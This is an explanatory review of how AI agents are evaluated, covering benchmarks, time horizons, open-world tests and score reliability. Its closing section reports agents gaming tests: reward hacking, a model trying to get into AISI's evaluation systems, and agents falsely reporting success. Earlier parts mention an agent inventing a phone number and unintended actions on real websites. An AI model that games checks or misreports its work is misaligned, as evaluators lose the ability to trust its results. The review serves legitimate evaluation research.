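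Even a good rubric avoids the conflict only briefly. Chandwani and Gupta intend theirs partly for training, and a model trained against a rubric will learn what the rubric rewards. Once someone adds the owner's unwritten preference about her two largest customers to the rubric, it becomes another written requirement.

Their experiment also shows how much feedback from a test can help an agent. In one setup, the harness checked each preview of a website and returned a message describing what was wrong and what to do next. Across 96 runs with such checks, agents recovered from 70% of their errors, and recovery depended strongly on how informative the error message was. The bookkeeping agent gets no such message when it puts the roofer's bill in the wrong category.

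### Code that passes and code that people keep

In software, maintainers apply a project's unwritten standards when they decide whether to merge a change into the official code. They can reject a change even if it passes every automatic test. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but couldn't easily be used as it stood, because it lacked its own tests, ignored the project's formatting or was poorly written.

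METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents and said whether they would merge them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had already merged, and approved only 68%. Maintainers are evidently inconsistent, or have raised their standards since. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

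Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. On average, the adjusted approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected repairs were only untidy, but others broke something else or didn't properly fix the bug. Kapoor and colleagues write that "most" passing solutions are not accepted, which is a slightly stronger claim than METR's adjusted figure supports.

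The agents may still have been capable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no comments, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Whatever later agents can do, a benchmark score establishes only that code passes the tests, not that the maintainers would accept it.

### Asking for judgment

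In November 2026, as part of the update that extended the time horizon, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported on tasks where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task was well chosen because METR's staff design evaluations for a living and would use a good one themselves, so their grading standard is close to the one such work would face in practice.

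Accounts of the outcome differ. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that none was good enough for METR to use. The first verdict is harsher, because a design can contain a useful idea and still need too much work to run.

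Both articles quote METR's own labels, which are milder than the articles themselves. The best evaluation designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design that narrowly clears the bar may still be less useful than a colleague's idea, so the labels and the press accounts can both be right. But saying only that METR found nothing useful leaves out a year of clear improvement.

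In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a test of this kind in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. One of the five tests in that evaluation was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). The answer key is other people's judgment, so a model can be scored automatically, but it gets a low mark for disagreeing with the raters even where they are wrong.

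Faisal says the judgment tasks are few, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study, "and especially to quantify". A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows improvement but not how much. It can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because nobody knows whether the next step up is as big as the last. Researchers at one organisation may also share tastes that others in the field don't.

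Still, METR has found the same split in other ways. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

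METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar divide for agents inside AI companies. The agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as optimising a program or finding security holes. They were significantly weaker when the work required strategic judgment or predicting what an opponent would do. The TasteVal experiments fit this pattern, since two models' advantage shrank sharply when the researchers withheld the running score.

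According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models also did less well on tasks its own employees assigned than on METR's original suite. Faisal gives the figures behind Naam's comparison, described earlier. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

The two samples of tasks are very different, which may help explain why these numbers are so small when agents can finish a week's work. Employees choose which tasks to give an agent. They may do the easy parts themselves, or write a two-line request that a colleague would understand only because of last week's meeting. The internal figures therefore measure both the model and how people use it. They are good evidence of how much help employees get, but the model might do more with a full explanation.

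### Three tests of paid work

Other evaluators start from work that someone has paid for. Two such benchmarks appeared about a month apart in autumn 2025, and their results seemed to contradict each other. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat a professional in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably.

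GDPval has 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. A model gets a request with any reference files and returns something like a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Another expert in the same occupation compares it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

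Since both use a professional's work as the standard, the grading probably explains less of the gap than the tasks do. The tasks differ in length, but length alone can't explain a success rate as low as 2.5% on the freelance projects. GDPval tasks take a professional about 7 hours on average, and the freelance projects took about 29. Under the constant-hazard formula, an agent that succeeds at 47.6% of 7-hour tasks would succeed at 0.476^(29/7), or about 5%, of 29-hour tasks. That estimate is too low for the freelance projects as a whole, because half of them took 11.5 hours or less. The formula predicts at least 30% success on those, which would make the overall rate at least 15%.

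The rest of the gap must come largely from the kind of work. Models read and write documents well, and most GDPval deliverables are documents. A freelance animator has to watch the animation, notice when a chair changes shape between two shots, and deliver files that open in the client's software. GDPval also spells out each request and supplies the material, which removes some of the work of clarifying the request and gathering material that a professional would do first.

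Agents' Last Exam, from June 2026, is stricter in another way. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks that an agent does on a virtual computer, using the profession's own software. Sun and colleagues count 1,490 task instances, of which 150 are public, 1,017 are private and 323 were still awaiting final checks. An agent must often switch between clicking through a desktop program and writing code. A scoring program compares the agent's output with a hidden reference or applies a fixed rubric.

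| Benchmark | Typical work | What counts as success | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional documents, about 7 hours | An expert rates it equal to or better than a professional's | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them visual | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Expert projects in specialised software | The output passes every check | Under 50% on the easiest tier, under 10% on the hardest |

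GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness got the best result on Agents' Last Exam. The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, where agents do tasks by typing commands. Across mainstream combinations of model and harness, the average on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam was below 1%, partly because work must pass every check to count. If a project has 20 independent checks and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, its work is 95% right on average but passes completely only 36% of the time. A client might accept some of the other 64% after a small correction, but a bridge design with one wrong load would be useless.

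Grading by expert preference, on the other hand, can be too generous. Two mediocre briefs can tie, and a reader comparing documents may not check every figure in them. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons. That is evidence about the quality of finished documents, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could do 83% of anyone's job. In a cheaper version, GDPval-AA, models do the grading. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people commonly report results this way, and that it turns a test based on expert opinion into something like an ordinary automatic benchmark.

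### Leaving the laboratory

Kapoor and colleagues go further and propose testing agents in the real world. They arrange evaluations in five levels, each taking more work than the last and capturing more of what an agent does.

| Level | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Multiple-choice science exams | People rarely use models this way |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench | Short interactions only |
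| Agent tasks scored on the outcome | SWE-bench | No view of how the agent got there |
| Agent tasks with a study of the logs | METR's time horizon | Still a closed setting with predefined tasks |
| Open-world evaluation | Publishing an app in a real app store | Hard to repeat or compare |

Kapoor and colleagues give five loose criteria for the top level: the agent works in a real setting, the job would take a person days or weeks, there are only one or a few tasks, people may step in when the agent gets stuck, and the evaluators judge the run mainly by reading its record closely rather than by averaging scores as a benchmark would. An evaluation needn't meet all five. In February 2026, for example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) for about $20,000. The agent worked in a closed environment, but Kapoor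 and colleagues include the project because it was one long job, with human intervention and a qualitative assessment.

Kapoor and colleagues run their own series of experiments, called CRUX. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to see whether the agent could handle everything around it, including signing the app, putting a privacy policy on a web page, filling in Apple's forms and getting through review.

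The agent succeeded, and the app went on sale. It made two errors, forgetting where the correct login details were stored and inventing a phone number for Apple's reviewers. One of these errors required a person to step in. The run cost about $1,000, but developing and submitting the app accounted for only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking the app's status during Apple's review.

A benchmark would probably have missed both the expense and the invented phone number. In a closed test, the review would be instant or absent, so the agent would have nothing to wait for. An automatic grader might well accept any string of digits in the phone field. The agent spent $975 on waiting, a failure that a developer could fix in an afternoon by having it check once an hour. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that app stores might soon face thousands of automatic submissions, and told Apple a month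 before they published.

Kapoor and colleagues allow human help because they want to know the most an agent can do. If a CAPTCHA stops the agent on the first page, the evaluator learns nothing about how it would handle the rest of the task. But a helper can easily supply the ability being tested. Telling the agent where its login details are is harmless if the claim is that agents can publish apps with some supervision, but not if the claim is that they can do so unattended. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state what help they allow and how much, and to publish the logs so that others can check.

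A single run supports only a limited conclusion, because one success is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. That may be enough for an early warning, since a spammer can afford to fail nineteen times out of twenty at $25 a try. A company that wants an agent to handle its app releases would need many more runs. One failure is even less informative, because an outage or a badly worded instruction may have caused it.

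Comparing two agents is harder still. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase it did badly, through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. In the second, Anthropic reported that the shop made a profit every week, although Wall Street Journal journalists talked the agent into giving everything away. But the second phase also had more locations and different customers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from its newer models. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one would help, but each would still deal with its own customers.

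Kapoor and colleagues plan further CRUX experiments on automating AI research and on AI governance, among other areas. The results could also give others ideas for benchmarks. The app experiment, for instance, might lead to a test of whether an agent invents details it doesn't have.

### When the test reaches real people

Repeating a live experiment burdens other people as well as the evaluator. A hundred runs of the app experiment would send Apple's reviewers a hundred pointless apps, the problem Kapoor and colleagues warned about. An agent with a real email account can mislead strangers who never agreed to take part in a test.

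Anthropic, one of the companies best placed to test agents in real settings, ran into this limit in October 2026. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Evaluators can build copies of websites, such as a bank's, where an agent can do no harm. But someone has to write the bank's replies, which will cover only the situations the writer thought of. Evaluators can also leave the agent in the real setting and have a person approve any action it can't undo, such as sending an email or submitting a form. The evaluator still sees that the agent tried to give Apple an invented phone number, but Apple never receives it. This takes a person's time throughout the run, and waiting for approval somewhat changes the conditions the evaluator wanted to test.

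## Diverse: what success on some tasks says about others

Even a realistic test covers only the tasks in it. If an agent gets the accounts right for thirty bakeries that use the same accounting program and sell similar products, a single trick could explain every pass, such as copying last year's categories and changing the figures. If the thirty tasks were instead as varied as a bakery's accounts, a broken website, a rent dispute and a seating plan, hardly any trick would work on more than one, so an incapable agent would need a new shortcut each time.

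A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent tasks that would carry about as much information as n correlated ones. It is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the results on any two tasks. If ρ is 0.2, thirty bakeries are equivalent to 4.4 independent tasks, and three hundred are equivalent to 4.9. The total can't exceed 5, however many bakeries are added.

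Varied tasks are less useful for measuring how well an agent does one kind of work, though. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent can do bakeries' accounts learns more from testing it on thirty bakeries' accounts than on one bakery's accounts and a seating plan.

### Which tasks the claim is about

Any claim that an agent "can do bookkeeping" is about some population of tasks. An accountancy firm could define one exactly by listing the 10,000 jobs it did last year, then test the agent on fifty drawn at random. The agent's success rate on those fifty would estimate its success rate on the other 9,950, and on next year's jobs if the firm's clients don't change much.

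Evaluators of general ability have no such list. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote in METR's note on limitations that METR makes tasks just ahead of what it expects future models to manage. This helps keep the test useful, but the tasks aren't a random sample of anyone's work, and none involves going back and forth with a person. METR has also looked at benchmarks in other fields and points out that they mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

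To see how much the sampling method matters, suppose someone had drawn the 31 tasks of eight hours or more that METR (2026) counts in version 1.1 of its suite at random from all work of that length. An agent passes 24 of them, just over three quarters, and an evaluator concludes that it would succeed at more than half of all such work. An agent with a true success rate of one half would have about a 0.002 chance of passing at least 24 of the 31. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, Shieber's bound on the chance of a false pass is much higher, at exp(−31/16), or about 0.14, because the bound is loose for small samples.

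So 31 random, independent tasks would be plenty for this modest claim. But if they come in groups of four near-copies that the agent passes or fails together, they amount to only about eight tasks. The chance of passing seven or eight of those by luck is 3.5%, about twenty times higher. No calculation can correct for kinds of work that the suite leaves out.

Stronger claims require far more tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. This fits the arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 tasks in a row, so 300 straight passes are just enough to rule out a lower rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Kwa adds that if the tasks aren't diverse enough, the evaluator may never sample the type that the agent would fail. Nearly all the tasks must also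 work correctly. If 2% of them are broken, no agent can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

### What schools and the armed forces found

School testing faced the same problem around 1990, when several American states began trying hands-on tasks. Pupils had to find which of three paper towels soaks up the most water, or work out what was inside a sealed box by wiring it to batteries and bulbs. Many people worried that teachers would disagree about the marks. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found that trained raters agreed very well, and that the main problem was how much a pupil's score depended on which task was chosen.

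They divided the variation in scores into parts: how good each person is overall, how hard each task is, how strict each rater is, and how unexpectedly well or badly a particular person does at a particular task. The last part, the person-by-task interaction, was the largest source of error in all five datasets they compared, including two in which service members did parts of their jobs under observation.

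| Test | People | Share of variation from person-by-task interaction | Reliability of a single task | Tasks needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California's science assessment | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

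Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. If one task has reliability r, the average of n tasks has a reliability of about nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). For mathematics, where r is 0.21, averaging fifteen tasks gives a reliability of 0.80. A marine rifleman who did well on one task, such as setting up a helicopter landing zone, might do badly on another, such as giving CPR, so ranking the riflemen dependably took 35 tasks.

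Longer tasks didn't remove the problem. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, concluded that a pupil might need 9 to 17 tasks of one to three hours each, which is 9 to 51 hours of testing for one subject.

Some of this variation may come from the day instead of the task. Most pupils did each task only once, so their scores couldn't distinguish being bad at the paper-towel experiment from having a bad morning. Lee Cronbach and others made this criticism, and *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* addresses it. In the one group that did two tasks twice, 26 pupils tested in May and again in October, 32% of the variation came from the combination of pupil and task, and 59% from the combination of pupil, task and date.

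Evaluators of AI can separate the effect of the task from luck much more easily, because they can run the same agent on the same task many times. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon. If it had an even chance of success on each of those, two thirds of the variation between single runs came from the task and one third from luck.

Shavelson and colleagues also tried replacing the experiments with cheaper tests. Pupils' notebooks were a good substitute for expert observation, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.84 on two tasks. Computer simulations and short written questions about the same experiments did worse. The average correlation between pairs of the four methods was only 0.42, so a paper test of electricity was only a rough guide to which pupils could work out what was in the box.

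The numbers in the table don't apply directly to AI, because reliability depends on how much the test-takers differ. A handful of tasks will separate a 2023 model from a 2026 model, but it takes more to separate two leading models released in the same month, just as it does to rank pupils in the same class.

### From one domain to another

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks to see whether its results for software held in other domains. Leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. An agent that could do programming tasks that take a person 100 minutes might manage only computer-operation tasks that take a person about two minutes.

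Computer use was improving about as fast as programming, though, and METR put it roughly two years behind. That is consistent with a 50-fold gap, which takes 5.6 doublings, or about 22 months at four months each, to close. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

One weakness may account for much of the gap in computer use. The OSWorld paper, which introduces a benchmark of tasks on a virtual desktop, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Such a weakness has the opposite effect to a shared shortcut, because it makes an agent fail at filing, booking and photo editing alike. Fifty varied failures may therefore be evidence of only one weakness, and a single improvement could raise scores across the whole domain.

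METR could not find a useful time horizon in some fields. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so length hardly mattered. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, which surprised METR because the work closely resembles its own tasks.

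These estimates are rough, partly because the human times were guessed. METR also had to assume how steeply success falls with task length where only an overall score was available. It suspects that people build benchmarks in fields that are about to see progress, which would make the trends look more alike than they are. METR still expected in 2026 that horizons across all economically valuable work would span several orders of magnitude.

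### One general ability, or several

Scores on different benchmarks nevertheless tend to rise and fall together. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

The correlation is compatible with large gaps between domains because it compares models with each other. If every newer model beats every older one at both programming and computer use, the rank correlation is perfect, even if the best model can complete hour-long programming tasks but only minute-long computer-use tasks.

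Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would explain such correlations. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to a public leaderboard and reviews earlier attempts by Ilić and Gignac, by Burnell and colleagues, and by Maimon and colleagues. Two other studies, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), use smaller sets of benchmarks.

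| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | One general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues (2026) | 60 | 44 | Eight |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One, with 75% of the variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | One, with 90% of the variance |
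| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | One |

Studies disagree partly because analysts use different rules for deciding when a further factor is large enough to keep. Zhu notes that the number of factors they find depends on the rule as much as on the data. The percentages aren't strictly comparable either, because some studies use principal components, a simpler method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that this method doesn't allow for the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an oddly worded prompt. The general pattern also has exceptions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on short programming exercises and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04.

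Zhu also tested whether the extra factors help predict scores. He left out each of four benchmarks of paid or agentic work in turn, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, although none of the usual rules for choosing the number of factors would have kept more than one. The average would do for most purposes, because the advantage of three factors is small and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though those methods fitted the data less well.

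A dominant factor could still have two different explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls them "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a contingent world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

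Release dates make the two hard to tell apart. Shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Controlling for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the true change could range from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks spanning many years have inflated correlations, and gives METR's time horizons as an example.

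Epoch found some evidence for the contingent view. After it removed the general component, which covered about half of the variance in its own collection, the next largest pattern was being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. The models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude, whose developer had concentrated on coding agents. The pattern wouldn't exist if training for one kind of work improved everything equally. Epoch calls the evidence weak because the pattern is barely distinguishable from noise.

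The two explanations predict different results on untested work. In a deep world, a model that is excellent at twelve benchmarks should also be good at the firm's accounts, with their "Misc 2" category and the owner's unwritten preferences, while in a contingent world it will be good at them only if its developer happened to train on something similar. High correlations among popular benchmarks are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because those benchmarks measure only what developers work on. Epoch suggests trying an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, but admits that nobody outside the companies knows what would be unusual for a model.

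### Short tests as predictors of long tasks

If scores move together, evaluators may be able to skip some of the expensive tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a high correlation between an adaptability test and SWE-bench. Three other simple tests in the study also had correlations above 0.8, so the result was not a fluke. One of the tests takes about ten steps, while many of the evaluations it predicts take hundreds. The study's forecasts of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars, which is normal for such work because there are so few models to compare. With eight models, for instance, an observed correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.99.

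Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial in *PACE*. They used 14 models' results on four agent benchmarks and on 19 benchmarks of short questions, which had nearly 60,000 questions in total. For each agent benchmark, they chose the 100 short questions that best predicted the models' scores on it. To check the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions using the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score.

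| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

Predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error but rank the models worst, as happens when the models' scores are similar. A guess near the average is then close for every model, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

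At Song and colleagues' prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost about $600, or $1.20 each, while most of the short questions cost no more than a cent or two each. An evaluator could also save money by running a random selection of the agent tasks, but she would have to spend roughly a hundred times as much to do as well as with the short questions.

The method picked odd questions, though. SWE-bench Verified consists of repairing code from written descriptions, yet of the 100 questions picked to predict its scores, 65 test understanding of images and only 7 involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all the models could already do the coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguished between the models, while visual puzzles did. Visual puzzles are therefore good predictors of which model repairs code best, even though repairing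 code doesn't involve looking at pictures. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles would probably make the prediction unreliable without improving the model's repairs. Song and colleagues accept that the method may fail for a model unlike the 14 they used, and recommend updating the set of models regularly.

Tests of reading long documents can be poor predictors of agent performance, even though agents have to use long records of their own work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models' results on such tests with their results on agent tasks in four domains. The correlations were weak in every domain and close to zero for coding and tool use. As with the visual puzzles, how closely a short test resembled part of the job was a poor guide to how well it predicted the result.

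A combined score seems to predict METR's time horizons better than any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale, which predicts most scores well, except those of specialised models. According to one reader's notes on the paper, a typical single benchmark explained 62% of the variation in time horizons, less than the combined score did. A few did better alone, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR.

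All these methods predict a model's overall score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to predict success on individual items, including items from benchmarks the method has never seen. It uses written rubrics to rate how much each item demands of abilities such as reasoning and domain knowledge, then uses a model's results to estimate the level of each demand it can handle. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same method, presents its main attraction as explaining failures. An evaluator can see which demand exceeded the model's level, which she could not learn from a test made up only of visual puzzles.

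*Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It estimates the contributions of the model and the harness separately, and predicts a task's difficulty from its description and files. An evaluator could then forecast how a new combination of model and harness would do on a task that nobody has run.

Forecasting a success rate is harder than forecasting a ranking. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents had to develop one program over 5 to 15 steps, each building on their own earlier code. Nine leading models made four attempts at each of 69 tasks. They often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. When they failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. A test of separate steps can miss this fault because the tester decides when each step is over.

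Peng and colleagues advise predicting the success rate on each task from its own stages, then averaging over tasks. Averaging over stages first can give the wrong answer when tasks differ. Suppose each task has four stages, and an agent always passes every stage of half the tasks but passes each stage of the others half the time. Its average pass rate per stage is 75%, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.75⁴, or 32%. The correct figure is 53%, because the agent completes all of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones.

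So a developer choosing between ten similar versions of a model could reasonably use a hundred short questions, but someone deciding whether to let an agent handle a firm's accounts unsupervised needs its actual success rate on tasks like the firm's. Most of this research also uses one benchmark to predict another, which leaves open whether either kind of score predicts performance in professional work, as Zhu points out about his own leaderboard.

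### Work samples in hiring

Employers have records of how people performed after they were hired, so psychologists can compare how well work samples and ability tests predict job performance. The usual measure is the correlation between a test score and later performance, often as rated by a supervisor. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of 85 years of this research. They reported correlations of 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for tests of general mental ability.

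Both figures have fallen since 1998. Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland reanalysed the studies of work samples in 2005 and got 0.33. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues kept that figure and lowered the one for general mental ability to 0.31, so the two kinds of test remain about equally good. Employers see the later performance only of the people they hire, which hides some of a test's value. Sackett and colleagues lowered the figure mainly because, they argued, earlier researchers had corrected too much for this. A correlation of 0.33 means that work samples account for 11% of the variation in job performance, compared with 29% for a correlation of 0.54.

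This record applies only loosely to AI. An employer who tests a mechanic by having him repair a gearbox doesn't need to check that he can also read a note from a colleague, recognise a customer he met yesterday and stop when someone shouts, because nearly every applicant can. An AI agent can be excellent at the tested task and poor at something no employer would think to test, so a work sample for an agent has to cover much more of the job. The correlations also describe differences between applicants for the same post, not whether any of them can do the job.

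In other ways, evaluators are better off than employers. A mechanic won't repair 300 gearboxes for a job interview, and if he did, the practice would make him more skilled than when he applied. An evaluator can give the same agent 300 different jobs, starting it afresh each time, and the firm can then use that same agent for its accounts.

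## False passes, false failures and whose ability was measured

A firm that tries an agent on 300 sets of accounts will learn the agent's success rate only if the scores are right. A grader can pass an agent that never did the bookkeeping, or fail one that would have finished with a larger budget. Even a correct score depends on the model, the harness, the budget and sometimes human help, although people usually attribute it to the model alone.

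### Passing without doing the work

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. AISI similarly defines cheating in its own tests as any action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules.

A model can cheat often and still have few false passes, because cheating produces a false pass only when it works. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. METR first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, then read every run on the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. Reading every run revealed far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

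Long tasks give an agent more chances to cheat. If an agent meets 50 opportunities to cut a corner and has an independent 2% chance of taking each one, it will cut at least one corner in 64% of runs. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check, and linked some tasks into chains to imitate longer work.

Cheating was common in the models of mid-2026. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, in which AISI had not prompted any model to cheat. One model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems while working on a task that was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. An honest agent would have failed that task however capable it was.

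METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs where it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
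| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by the usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If the cheating counted as success, Sol would seem more than twenty times as capable to someone who reads hours as a scale of capability.

The range is wide because the curve for recent models is shallow, so a modest change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, honestly completing three, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a METR-style curve with β of 0.6, those rates give horizons of 3.9, 16 and 66 hours.

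If the agent had worked honestly in the four runs where it cheated, it might have passed none of them, all of them or any number in between, so its honest success rate lies between 30% and 70%. Discarding those runs gives the right answer only if they were no harder than the rest. If the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimate is too high. But if it takes shortcuts even on tasks it could do properly, counting the four runs as failures makes the estimate too low. The evaluator can find the honest rate by closing the loophole and running those tasks again.

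METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, describes a model that hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt. When the prompt told it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it hacked in 95%.

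Anthropic has measured the effect of such instructions on impossible tasks, where any pass must be false. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of its results, reports that an instruction against hacking cut Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%. On impossible tasks that involve using a computer through its screen, the rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%. With the same kind of instruction, the older Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5% on the coding problems but rose from 24.0% to 31.6% on the computer tasks.

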